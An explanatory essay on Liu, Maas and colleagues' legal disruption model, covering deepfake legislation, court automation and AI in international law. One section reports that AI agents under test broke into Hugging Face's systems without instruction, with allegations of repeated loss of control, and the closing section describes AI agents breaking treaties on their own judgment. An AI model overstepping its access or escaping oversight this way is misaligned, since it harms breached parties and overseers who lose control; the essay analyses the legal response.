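# AI-driven legal and governance disruption in the model of Hin-Yan Liu, Matthijs Maas and colleagues

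## What is the legal disruption model, and how does a disruption begin?

The legal disruption model describes how a new technology, or the way people use it, unsettles the assumptions, principles or processes on which legal rules rest. Most legal writing about AI is instead about which rules should govern a particular product, such as a driverless car. The model has two stages. The first traces how a technology comes to disrupt a legal system, and the second sorts the results into legal development, legal displacement and legal destruction.

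Matthijs Maas set out the model's three outcomes in *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), when he was a doctoral student in law at the University of Copenhagen. He applied them only to international law and described them as patching, substitution and erosion. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2020), which he wrote with five co-authors, extended the outcomes to legal systems in general and added a preceding account of how a disruption starts. The lead author was Hin-Yan Liu, who coordinated a Copenhagen research group with the same name as the paper; the others were John Danaher, Luisa Scarcella, Michaela Lexer and Léonard Van Rompaey. Liu, Maas and colleagues expected the model to fit other emerging technologies "with minor modifications".

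Maas then brought the scheme back to the international level and renamed it. By March 2021, Maas (2021), in *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*, was using an "AI Governance Disruption" framework. The same idea runs through Maas's doctoral thesis, which Liu and Kristian Lauta supervised and which later grew into the book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Maas, 2025). Chapter 5 of the book is titled "Governance Disruption: How AI Changes International Law". According to Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, the chapter covers situations where technology not only creates borderline cases but also undermines the substance of law, the ways people make and apply it, and its political foundations. The other two parts of the book's framework concern the social changes that AI brings and the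 overlapping international institutions that try to govern it. Although the chapter title refers only to international law, Maas holds in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'* that many of the book's insights also apply to domestic law.

### Why a general model

Liu and colleagues wanted a general model because they thought lawyers and legislators were handling AI one application at a time. On their account, a law against one sort of deepfake (AI-forged video or audio) treats a symptom rather than the cause. Autonomous weapons and driverless cars raise many of the same questions, such as who is liable for harm, how to prevent chains of accidents that nobody foresaw, and whether the machine counts as an actor or an object. Yet specialists in the law of war and specialists in traffic law work on these questions separately. Problems that get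 publicity then tend to be addressed first, and immediate practical problems draw attention away from slower effects on the legal system as a whole. Writing rules for a single use also means assuming that the technology and the society around it will stay as they are.

Liu, Maas and colleagues add a reason specific to AI. Legal systems divide the world into persons, who can bear rights and duties, and things, which cannot, and some AI systems do not fit neatly into either category. Deciding how to classify them may force lawyers to define concepts such as responsibility more precisely than they have ever needed to.

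A shared vocabulary helps when the same question recurs in different fields, but Liu and colleagues also suggest that one coherent approach could replace separate regimes for vehicles, weapons and trading software. They support this with examples of narrow laws that disappointed, but name no broad law that did better. Broad technology laws have also failed. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of Maas's book, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) recalls the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by jail.

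A sceptic can also doubt that AI disrupts law very much. Courts and legislatures adjust rules gradually, and Liu and colleagues concede that legal systems can absorb moderate shocks surprisingly well. They answer that disruption may come indirectly, through political, economic or cultural shifts that upset a settled legal balance without breaking any particular rule. That possibility is a good reason to keep watch, but it isn't evidence that such disruption has happened. Chesterman finds that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover. He rejects the idea that regulation needs a complete overhaul, and credits Maas with not overplaying the point.

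### Two earlier debates

The model draws on two arguments among American legal scholars. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook compared the study of internet law to a "law of the horse". Easterbrook argued that a course on cyberspace would teach students as little as a course on every legal problem involving horses, and that students should learn general rules and apply them. In 1999 Lawrence Lessig agreed that legal education should illuminate the entire law, but replied that studying cyberspace did this by showing where law reaches its limits in steering behaviour and what else can steer it, such as the design of software.

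Drawing on this exchange, Liu and colleagues warn lawyers not to rush to close the gaps that AI exposes in the law. Lawyers learn to close gaps because gaps make law uncertain, but if they do so too quickly, they lose the chance to ask why the rules had those gaps. Liu and colleagues therefore use AI to examine the rest of the law, rather than proposing AI law as a separate subject. This approach is close to Lessig's position and still meets Easterbrook's demand.

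The later debate, about robots, began when Calo (2015) asked what robot law could learn from cyberlaw. Calo proposed that lawyers identify a technology's "essential qualities" and use them to work out what the law must do. For robots, Calo named embodiment (they act physically on the world), emergence (they behave in ways their programmers did not dictate) and social valence (people respond to them as something between a thing and a person).

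Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, objected that the qualities of a technology that look essential often reflect how people currently use it. In 1991 an observer might have said that the Internet was by nature anonymous and unaffected by borders. By 1999 it was clearer that states could control features of its traffic, and concern had moved to filtering and surveillance. By 2008 its most prominent feature seemed to be how easily it let people organise. Balkin made a similar point about physical injury, which Calo had put near the centre of robot law. Physical injury stands out to lawyers partly because American judges and Congress had already limited liability for many other harms from digital technology. Balkin advised asking what a technology makes "salient", meaning which problems it moves from the background of social life to the foreground.

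Liu and colleagues side with Balkin, arguing that any list of essential qualities will be incomplete and will fix in place the worries of the year it was written. But they also make two criticisms of him. The first is that he treats technology as revealing latent problems and understates its power to create new ones. This is a little unfair, since Balkin wrote that people innovate as they struggle over a technology, "leading to new problems for law". The second criticism is stronger. Balkin's idea of salience doesn't rank problems, so a regulator who faces several salient ones can't use it to decide which to address first. Liu and colleagues respond by admitting only structural problems into their own model, which excludes minor problems but doesn't rank the remaining ones.

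### From affordance to disruptive moment

Stage one has three steps. First, a technology gives someone an affordance, a possibility for action. Second, someone acts on it. Third, people in the legal system see the resulting behaviour as a problem that existing law does not handle. Liu and colleagues call this point the disruptive moment.

The word "affordance" comes from James Gibson, a psychologist of visual perception, who used it for whatever an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. Donald Norman later applied it to designed objects and stressed that an affordance is a relation between an object and its user, so it depends on the user's abilities. He also distinguished affordances from the signs that tell users what they can do, since a possibility that nobody notices is of no use to a designer. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, see unnoticed possibilities as the dangerous ones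 for a legal system, because people can discover them suddenly.

Liu and colleagues adapt a classification by Vlad Glăveanu, who wrote on creativity, to describe three obstacles that can keep an affordance from being used. Removing any one of these obstacles can start a disruption.

An *uninvented* affordance is one for which nobody yet has the technical means. Liu, Maas and colleagues give the example of pervasive surveillance. Governments and others had long wanted to make social life transparent and controllable, and the combination of sensors, large data sets and AI analysis may have made this possible. Disruptions of this kind are the easiest to foresee because they depend on an identifiable invention. Calo's method also works best here, since the new capacity follows from the characteristics of the technology. Liu, Maas and colleagues acknowledge this affinity, so they retain much of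 Calo's approach even though they prefer Balkin's.

An affordance is *unperceived* when the means to use it exist but people are not aware of it, as with a security flaw that nobody has found yet. Its discovery can abruptly upset the law, long after the invention that made it possible. Sometimes the idea alone is enough, because lawyers who argue about an untried use may find that existing rules contradict one another. The three-step sequence is therefore looser than it first appears. In their general account, Liu, Maas and colleagues require someone to act on the affordance, but they also accept disruptions that begin in discussion alone.

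Lawmaking based on such foresight has a mixed record. States banned exploding bullets and blinding lasers before they were used, but international lawyers also proposed a treaty for the centre of the Earth in the 1960s and tried to regulate weather control a decade later. Liu and colleagues do not dismiss these efforts, because they consider preparing for reasonably foreseeable uses a sensible precaution. However, they note that a treaty written for a fixed set of expected problems can make the law less able to adapt to unexpected ones.

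An *unexploited* affordance is one that people know about and could use, but don't for moral or other normative reasons. In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed connecting AI to the US nuclear force. They thought that the shrinking time leaders would have to react to an attack threatened deterrence. In the model's terms, the means existed and people had recognised the possibility, but serious objections stood in the way. Liu and colleagues predicted a new set of disruptive moments if that resistance gave way. It may have grown stronger since then. Chesterman, drawing on Maas's book, reports that a red line on AI in nuclear command and control appears to be gaining support. If states do adopt one, they will have used law to preserve an obstacle to disruption, a possibility the model tends to obscure because it presents law as responding to disruption.

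The obstacles often disappear in the order given here, years apart, so a single invention can cause several disruptive moments that look unrelated to each other or to the invention. They may also disappear at different times in different countries. A regulator who follows only what laboratories release will therefore see some disruptions early and miss others until people are already acting on them.

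Liu and colleagues also distinguish disruptions by who brings the technology in. Disruption is *extrinsic* when people adopt a technology for their own reasons and the law has to react. Driverless cars, for example, have consequences for the highway code, though companies do not develop them to obey it better. Disruption is *intrinsic* when the legal system itself encourages the technology. Police may adopt facial recognition to enforce existing criminal law, for instance, but its wider effects on behaviour and on other legal norms may then undermine that law. In stage two, intrinsic disruption often leads to displacement, while destruction usually has an extrinsic source.

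One outcome is legal development, in which lawmakers or courts clarify, extend or repeal existing law, or make new law, and law keeps its basic form. Another is legal displacement, in which technology automates legal work or replaces legal rules as the means of steering behaviour. The third is legal destruction, in which attempts to regulate keep failing or the conditions that support legal authority weaken.

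Liu and colleagues use drones to show that one technology can produce all three at once. Drones create a need for new rules on liability, privacy and no-fly zones (development), strengthen police monitoring and surveillance (an opening for displacement), and help gangs smuggle drugs past traditional controls (an opening for destruction). Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether these effects amplify or cancel one another. For instance, police drones might catch the smugglers' drones, or the need to catch them might justify surveillance that requires more privacy law.

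### Recognising a disruption

Liu and colleagues' model covers only changes that displace core legal presumptions, subvert legal principles or systematically distort how the legal system works, which excludes most legal questions about technology. They take an example of an excluded change, electric car windows, from Lyria Bennett Moses, a scholar of law and technology. Traffic rules apply to cars with electric windows, and nobody writes an article asking for the rules to be clarified. The technology need not be AI, or even a machine. Private military companies count as disruptive because they upset the legal arrangements for controlling the use of force and assigning responsibility for it.

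The test is hard to apply between those two extremes. Liu and colleagues say that "disruptive" cannot be defined precisely, because what counts depends partly on the context and on the people affected. The disruptive moment can also be gradual. Nuclear weapons may have brought a sudden realisation that the existing legal order was no longer adequate, but in other cases strain builds up until it becomes obvious. Liu and colleagues admit that they describe the disruptive moment in the abstract, and that identifying one in real time would take more detail than they provide. This is a considerable gap, because the model's second stage depends on that moment having occurred.

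They offer two ways of working around it. When the model is used *descriptively*, a disruption is whatever lawyers and officials already treat as a problem beyond the reach of current law. An analyst can then trace how it arose and what resulted from it without questioning their judgment. But the analysis always comes late, because it can't start until the strain is severe enough for the legal system to notice, and the authors had criticized existing legal scholarship for being reactive in just this way. The descriptive use is also hard to reconcile with the high threshold. Lawyers once treated weather control as a pressing matter, and an analyst who accepts their judgment has no grounds for calling that a false alarm.

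An analyst who uses the model *predictively* asks what ought to count as a disruption, whether or not lawyers have noticed it. The analyst can then challenge hype, for example by asking whether the dilemmas over whom a driverless car should hit are a plausible way for such cars to fail. The analyst can also warn about problems while they are still small. But this use requires a standard from outside the model, and Liu and colleagues suggest three sources for it.

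The most modest standard is the regulators' own stated aims. Suppose a government tries to reduce unemployment by restricting migration, when the real cause is automation. The analyst can say that regulators have responded to the wrong disruption without disputing their goal. A more ambitious standard, taken from the legal theorist Roger Brownsword, is whether a technology threatens the basic conditions that people need to hold and express values at all. Finally, the analyst can rely on political principles and object to AI surveillance, for example, even where it raises no legal problem.

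Liu and colleagues take no position on which standard is best. Two analysts could therefore apply the predictive version to the same surveillance system and disagree about whether it disrupts the law, and the model provides no way to resolve their disagreement.

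## What new law does AI call for?

Once people in the legal system accept that AI has exposed a problem, the least drastic response is to mend existing law. This is called legal development, and it ranges from a judge clarifying a definition to states signing a new treaty. Liu and colleagues sort the problems that might call for it using a taxonomy by Lyria Bennett Moses, which Maas had already applied to international law. In this taxonomy, a new technology can create a need to write rules where none exist, clarify how existing rules apply, correct their scope, or replace rules that no longer serve their purpose.

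### The four needs

A *gap* opens when a technology makes possible conduct that no existing rule addresses. Liu and colleagues give the example of military AI that can track a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could strike back after an attack, and states hide some of their weapons to preserve that ability. AI that found the hidden weapons could destabilize deterrence, and Liu and colleagues think preventing this might take an entirely new treaty or institution. By contrast, states could plausibly deal with autonomous weapons by adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose modular structure allows for additions.

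*Uncertainty* arises when rules exist but nobody is sure how they apply. A new thing may fit no legal category, fit two categories with conflicting rules, or blur the line between categories. For example, AI systems that act autonomously and unpredictably blur the line between agents and objects. A legislature or a court can respond by sharpening the definitions.

Rules have the *wrong scope* when their wording covers too much or too little. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that under US company law someone could set up a limited liability company and use its operating agreement to hand control to an AI system. Thomas Burri added that if such a company were established in one EU member state, all the others would have to recognise it as a legal person. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this, but if they did, lawmakers would have a loophole to close. Laws against animal cruelty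 might be too narrow, since they don't cover the abuse of lifelike robots, even if it outrages the public.

*Obsolescence* means that a law no longer does what lawmakers wrote it to do, sometimes because the conduct it regulates has disappeared. If machines replaced soldiers on the battlefield, the rules on treating prisoners of war would have almost nobody to protect. Liu and colleagues concede that this is probably rare, since technology more often adds new kinds of behaviour than removes old ones. An unused rule also does little harm, unless a judge relies on it for guidance.

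Obsolescence matters more when the assumption that justified a law no longer holds. The right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights assumes that societies need and can provide jobs for a large share of their people. If AI made much of the population unemployable, that right would lose its basis, as would many of the rules states have made through the International Labour Organization. Lawmakers might then have to protect other sources of meaning and income.

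A law can also become obsolete because it costs too much to enforce. When investigators cannot easily tell real footage from forged footage, they have to do more work to prove what happened, both in domestic courts and in human rights inquiries. Governments sometimes respond by trying to restrict the technology, as when New York's police demanded in 2019 that Google stop its Waze app from showing drink-driving checkpoints. At other times they require a design that keeps the law enforceable. When digital telephone networks made wiretapping difficult, the US government told telephone companies to choose designs that allowed it. Liu and colleagues expected that governments would seldom ban AI to deal with obsolescence, because its techniques have too many legitimate uses.

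The taxonomy is useful mainly because each need calls for a different remedy, but its categories overlap. An analyst could call submarine tracking a gap, or could equally say that it defeats an assumption behind existing nuclear agreements. Many of the examples are also speculative. Deepfakes are a better test because governments have been legislating on them since 2019.

### Deepfakes

Liu and colleagues place deepfakes under two of the four needs. One is wrong scope, because existing privacy rules might not extend to forged images. The other is obsolescence through the cost of enforcement, because forgeries make evidence harder to rely on. The first laws on deepfakes mostly dealt with scope. In the summer of 2019, Virginia extended its revenge pornography law to deepfakes. That autumn, California restricted deceptive audio and video in elections, and China issued rules on deepfakes and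 fake news online.

Liu and colleagues thought that these laws put too much weight on the difference between AI forgeries and "cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing tools. The laws' focus on pictures also neglected forged text, which might prove more useful for political manipulation. They traced both faults to a failure to address the general problem that digital technology increasingly lets some people control what others perceive. They also warned that treating deepfakes as a separate problem tempts governments to rely on detection software, which forgers soon learn to defeat.

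The US Congress has since corrected the first of these faults. The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Online platforms had another year to prepare, and must now remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), from the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, confirms that the Act covers real photographs as well as forgeries made with any software, so victims don't have to show that AI was involved. Congress defined the wrong by the harm it does, as the "cheap fakes" criticism implied it should.

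The Act still covers only intimate images, though, and Congress has continued to take up one harm at a time. PYMNTS's *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Senate committee advanced a separate bill on unauthorised AI-generated replicas.

Other lawmakers have targeted the companies that build the tools. Two EU bans on tools for making sexual fakes of real people took effect on 2 December 2026, according to CaraComp's *EU AI Act Deepfakes* (2026), a guide from a face recognition company. The bans do not appear to require anyone to delete images already online. Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued to block the ban. In *nudify*, a series of posts on the website Techdirt, Masnick condemns such apps but considers the Minnesota law almost certainly unconstitutional because it is overbroad.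 A law on a narrow subject can evidently still be written too broadly. The EU and Minnesota bans go against the trend Liu and colleagues expected, although they prohibit a use of AI rather than the underlying technique.

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, goes beyond images and requires companies to mark AI-generated content, including text. This resembles the wiretapping rule because companies must design their systems so that others can detect the output. It also addresses the complaint about forged text. But Masnick, Beadon and colleagues argue in *deepfakes*, another Techdirt series, that the requirement is aimed at a threat that never really materialised, and that most of the burden will fall on people who use the tools properly.

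Later law therefore supports Liu and colleagues' criticism of statutes that single out a technique. It gives less support to the idea that broader rules would work better, because the EU's rule on text has also attracted serious criticism. No legislature has addressed the general problem of controlling what people perceive, perhaps because "perception control" describes a worry about society rather than conduct that a statute could prohibit.

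### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without direct human instruction. A person who did the same would probably have broken US hacking law, according to *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI.

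Bonta, the California Attorney General, sued OpenAI under existing law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on the doctrine of public nuisance, which lets a state act against conduct that endangers the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable". Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and says it has strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

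Lawmakers wrote the unfair competition law in sweeping terms so that it would reach new forms of deception, according to a 1962 judgment that Bonta's office cites in *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*. California also has a law on the most advanced AI models, which makes the largest developers publish safety protocols and report critical safety incidents. However, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, from the US privacy group EPIC, notes that legislators dropped several testing and safety requirements after the governor vetoed an earlier version. This leaves a gap, and Bonta has to rely on general duties when arguing how a company should test its models.

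He can also avoid the question of whether an AI system is an agent or an object, because he is suing over the company's own decisions and statements. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, had already removed part of that uncertainty by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, which may be one reason why Bonta stresses that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The section is a good example of small-scale legal development, because legislators ruled out one argument without deciding what an AI system is.

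The uncertainty remains in criminal law. Lawmakers wrote the intent requirements of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for human offenders. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point out that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system commits the intrusion. They suggest that prosecutors could use a provision on reckless damage if a company disabled safeguards while its models had some connection to the outside world. They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread and caused damage without further direction from him.

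Neither route is certain to work. The provision on recklessness still requires someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Morris had released his program on purpose. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises the same difficulty because it requires an offender to know that the access is unauthorised. How that requirement applies to the operator of an autonomous agent is untested, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026).

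The suit also suggests that even a well-drafted law will be expensive for a state to enforce if the developer holds most of the records of what its agents did. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

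Old doctrine seems able to handle this case without new law, at least where the target is a company and the remedy is civil. But the case is only weeks old, and a court may not accept that testing an AI model can be a public nuisance.

### Can existing law absorb most of this?

Critics of the call for new law think that cases like this will be typical. Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, have argued that existing international regimes could accommodate many of AI's challenges. Nuno Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity, makes a similar argument about cyber operations between states. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that whether an operation counts as an armed attack depends on its scale and effects. A state is also responsible for its armed forces and other organs even when they disobey instructions. Marques argues that a state that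 deploys an AI cyber tool without adequate testing is responsible for the harm it could reasonably have foreseen, and that no one has to establish what the operator or the machine intended. He concludes that AI creates no legal vacuum.

Liu and colleagues accept that existing legal tools could handle many of these changes in principle, but argue that they may still fail in practice. Old concepts may not extend far enough, courts and legislatures may act too late, and governments may be unwilling to act at all.

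Marques describes a gradual shift in doctrine from what states intended to what they caused, which Liu and colleagues would call legal development. The two sides disagree mainly about how much adjustment AI will require. Marques's solution works best where the law doesn't require proof of intent, but criminal law often does, as the hacking statutes show. It also deals with harm that has already occurred, so it would do little about AI that tracks nuclear submarines, because that capability may unsettle deterrence before anyone fires a weapon.

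If old laws cope because they are broad, lawmakers might conclude that they should write new ones broadly too, without referring to any particular technology. Rayón-Viña regards the difficulty of doing this as perhaps the most problematic aspect of Maas's approach. A law has to be general enough not to go out of date, but general wording can make it too broad to work well and too imprecise for people to apply consistently. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is broad enough to catch spouses who share a password, yet it may not cover a company whose AI agents break into another company's systems. California's unfair competition law has proved more adaptable because it prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices of any kind and leaves the details to judges. But a company may not learn exactly what the law required of it until a court has ruled.

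### No reform, or piecemeal reform

Sometimes a disruption leads to no legal change. Liu and colleagues call this the default outcome and attribute it to neglect, lobbying or deadlock. They distinguish it from a false alarm, in which the law stays the same because it never needed to change. If the disruption is real, they do not expect the default to last, because the strain on the law will grow until it causes another disruption or starts to wear the law down. This is difficult to test, because an observer during a long quiet period could not tell whether the alarm was false or the strain was still building.

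The suit against OpenAI suggests another way the default can come about. If states can win such cases under consumer law, prosecutors will have less reason to try the hacking statutes. Courts may then never consider the question of an AI agent's intent, and the law would stay uncertain.

Reform has risks too, because lawmakers who develop the law separately in each field may produce laws that diverge. Liu and colleagues fear that the legal system would then become less coherent and less able to absorb the next disruption, which would make displacement or destruction more likely. Deepfake law in the United States shows how quickly separate laws can accumulate. By October 2026, 48 of the 50 states had their own laws on sexual deepfakes, according to CaraComp's *Deepfake Nudes* (2026). The Take It Down Act does not override the states' own procedures for removing such images, according to the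 *National Law Review*. But overlapping laws are not necessarily incoherent, and although they give platforms more procedures to follow, they also give victims more than one way to get an image removed. It remains a conjecture that such overlap weakens a legal system as a whole.

Liu and colleagues also see a danger in deeper reforms. If lawmakers work out what responsibility means for a machine that acts unpredictably, they may have to reconsider what it means for human beings, and so unsettle doctrines that other fields of law depend on. Even successful repairs to the rules can distract lawyers from the possibility that officials are already using technology to pursue the same ends with less reliance on rules.

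## When does AI take over the work of law?

Legal displacement usually begins as an intrinsic disruption, one inside the legal system. The police, judges and officials who make and enforce the law use AI themselves, and may find they can get the same results with less of the usual legal process. This differs from legal development, in which lawmakers repair rules that other people's use of AI has strained. Displacement can take the form of *automation*, in which the rules remain and machines help officials write, apply or enforce them, or *replacement*, in which officials or companies design people's surroundings so that nobody has to state or obey a rule.

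### Automation and replacement

A camera that reads number plates and issues speeding fines automates an existing rule. Drivers can still break the limit, and they can dispute the fine in court. If the car's software caps its speed instead, drivers can no longer choose to exceed the limit, and they may not know what it is.

Liu and colleagues base their account of replacement on Lessig's four means of regulating behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. A town that wants slower traffic can fine drivers, encourage neighbours to disapprove of speeding, charge for road use, or build speed bumps. Speed bumps are architecture in Lessig's sense, which also includes software design. Roger Brownsword calls designing places and products so that people cannot do the unwanted thing "technological management".

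Liu and colleagues expect AI to strengthen markets and architecture as alternatives to law. A speed bump treats every driver alike, but an AI system can adjust the options each person sees. Officials could use such systems to "hypernudge" people, steering them with prompts that change as data about them comes in.

A government may choose replacement, but it can also happen without a plan, when lawmakers are slow and others deal with the problem in their own ways. Liu and colleagues think the unplanned route is more worrying, because people are less likely to notice it and will find it harder to reverse. One of their examples of enforcement through technology is Content ID, the software YouTube uses to find copyrighted material in videos. They cite Leron Solomon, who complained that it flagged videos that infringed nobody's rights. Content ID does not fit neatly into either category. Copyright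 law remains in force, but for many people who upload videos, the software settles the matter in practice.

Some legal scholars call the most ambitious form of automation the legal singularity. A system that could predict the outcome of any case from its facts could also tell people in advance exactly what the law required of them. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a fixed speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. Rules are clear but rigid, while standards are flexible but leave people unsure until a judge has ruled. A personal instruction for every situation would be both clear and flexible, so the distinction would disappear. Liu and colleagues still count this as incomplete displacement, because a legal order would survive and its enforcement would probably improve. But for someone who received instructions all day, it might differ little from technological management.

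### Predicting judgments and scoring defendants

Early evidence that machines could do legal work came largely from research on the European Court of Human Rights. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained a program on 584 of the court's cases about torture, fair trials and private life. In half of the cases on each topic, the court had found that the state violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Using patterns in the words, the program predicted the outcome correctly 79% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. However, the researchers lacked access to the parties' original filings and used published judgments instead. The court wrote these after hearing the cases, so its descriptions of the facts may have hinted at the results.

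Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling later covered nine articles of the Convention and reached 75% accuracy on average. When they trained their program on older cases and tested it on newer ones, as real forecasting requires, accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. They also reached 65% using only the judges' surnames, nearly as high as with the text of the cases, so the program had probably not learned much law.

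Meanwhile, courts in the United States were using software in sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The judge explained the sentence partly by citing his high score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. Its maker treated the method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the program had produced it, and that this denied him due process.

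In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but restricted the use of COMPAS risk scores. It required reports containing the scores to include a warning to judges about the program's limitations, and it barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. COMPAS supplied one piece of information and a human judge passed sentence, so the automation was limited.

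### What officials have handed to AI

Chinese courts have since gone further. The Australian Academy of Law's *Commentary on John Tasioulas* describes a platform that analyses a case and drafts a judgment, which the judge then reviews and signs. The commentary cites an April 2025 report in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that the platform had handled more than 15,000 cases and raised efficiency by nearly 40%. Those figures do not measure how often judges changed the drafts. If they rarely did, the software was in effect deciding the cases.

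Governments have also begun to use AI outside the courts. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates set up an office to draft and revise legislation with AI. Later that year Albania's prime minister named a virtual AI minister and put it in charge of public procurement. The essay *A World Without Order and the Machine that Runs It* treats the appointment as a sign of how readily people let political responsibility pass to technical systems. A ministerial title is poor evidence of that, because it doesn't show who chooses the winning bids or who answers for a bad contract.

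These are all cases of automation, because the government kept its laws and used AI to help prepare, draft or apply them. So far there is much less evidence of governments using AI to do without rules altogether.

### Objections, and how the law responds

Langford's *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (2020) describes how people concerned with human rights have reacted to automated public decisions. The reaction is mixed but more negative than positive. Supporters hope for wider access to legal services and more predictable decisions. Critics fear arbitrary treatment, inequality and new forms of social control.

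Liu and colleagues cite more specific objections. One is Loomis's complaint about opacity, that people can't contest reasons they can't see. Another is that officials may trust a machine too much, especially when its interface is badly designed. Rebecca Crootof raised this concern about "cyborg justice", in which humans and AI decide together. It applies to the Chinese platform, since a busy judge with a finished draft has a strong incentive to sign it. A human signature may therefore protect defendants less than it appears to.

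Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues raised a problem that would remain even if the machines made no mistakes. Lawmakers have often written laws assuming that the police will miss many offences and choose to ignore others. A fine that seems reasonable when one speeding driver in a hundred pays it could become oppressive if cameras caught everyone. On this view, some inefficiency in enforcement protects the public. But leniency that depends on which officer is watching is itself unfair, and legislators could respond to perfect enforcement by lowering the penalties.

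That response would be legal development, and Liu and colleagues expect displacement to cause a good deal of it. Once people learn that officials are using a new tool, they challenge its legality, and courts or legislators have to make rules for it. Wiretapping, fingerprinting and DNA tests changed how the police gathered evidence and then led to new law on what evidence courts would accept. In *Loomis*, a legal challenge to the use of a risk score led to new limits on how judges could use such scores. In 2019 San Francisco went further and banned its own agencies from using facial recognition.

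This feedback works only if people know a machine has affected them. Loomis could challenge the use of his score because it appeared in a report to the judge. People who don't know that software has hidden an option from them have no decision to appeal. Replacement could therefore escape the legal challenges that automation tends to provoke, which makes it more worrying than the few examples so far suggest.

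### An automated international law?

In *International Law Does Not Compute*, Maas thought the prospects for an "automated international law" were slim, but allowed that AI might help enforce compliance. Thomas Burri had already argued that international law offered too little data for AI to learn to make sound legal assessments.

Deeks (2020) disagreed with Burri in *High-Tech International Law*, pointing to thousands of investment treaties and to states' submissions to the United Nations. Private law firms were already using software to find precedents, review contracts and predict how cases would end, while government lawyers working on treaties had hardly begun to use it. Deeks argued that these government lawyers should catch up, partly because rivals such as China might gain an advantage by moving first.

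She imagines the United States negotiating an extradition treaty with Russia, which already has 50 such treaties. American lawyers and data scientists analyse those treaties to find the usual terms and anticipate what Russia will ask for. They search Russian social media, learn that a clause on political offences will be contentious, and draft it accordingly. During the talks they secretly film the Russian delegation and run emotion recognition software on the video to detect deception. The text analysis is easy to picture in practice, but the secret filming could do the negotiations more harm than good if the Russians found out.

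Deeks proposes that machines should support the people who do these tasks, not take over from them. She expects cheap, simple tools to help states that have few lawyers, but the most advanced ones to favour states that are already powerful.

Maas also moved from asking whether automation would happen to asking what effects it would have. In his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, submitted in September 2020, he considered how AI might support or undermine the monitoring, enforcement and arbitration of treaties. In his 2021 paper on governance displacement, he described three ways AI could displace international law. States could automate rule-making and dispute settlement, automate monitoring and enforcement, or replace legal rules with technical controls on behaviour.

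The 2021 paper also covers how these changes would affect the fragmentation of international law. States have negotiated treaties on trade, human rights and the environment separately, so their obligations can conflict, and no single court has the authority to resolve all the conflicts. Maas identified ten roles that AI could play. As a "canary in the coal mine", it could reveal where separate regimes need to be reconciled, but it could also create new conflicts between them. Even modest automation might shield international law from fragmentation, or patch, cure or accelerate the fragmentation that exists. AI could also help some states more than others, shift their values, or serve as a weapon against the legal order. The list is useful, but it covers so many outcomes that hardly any event could prove it wrong.

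### Treaty-following AI

A more definite proposal came in December 2025 with *Treaty-Following AI*, which Matthijs Maas's staff profile at the Institute for Law & AI lists among his publications. It concerns AI agents, systems that can pursue a goal with little further instruction. A state's agents might break a treaty without being ordered to, because they judged that this would benefit the state. *Treaty-Following AI* calls such agents "henchmen". They have no conscience, need not fear prosecution and are unlikely to leak to the press. Other governments could not easily tell whether an official had ordered a breach, so even a state that meant to keep its promises would struggle to prove that intention.

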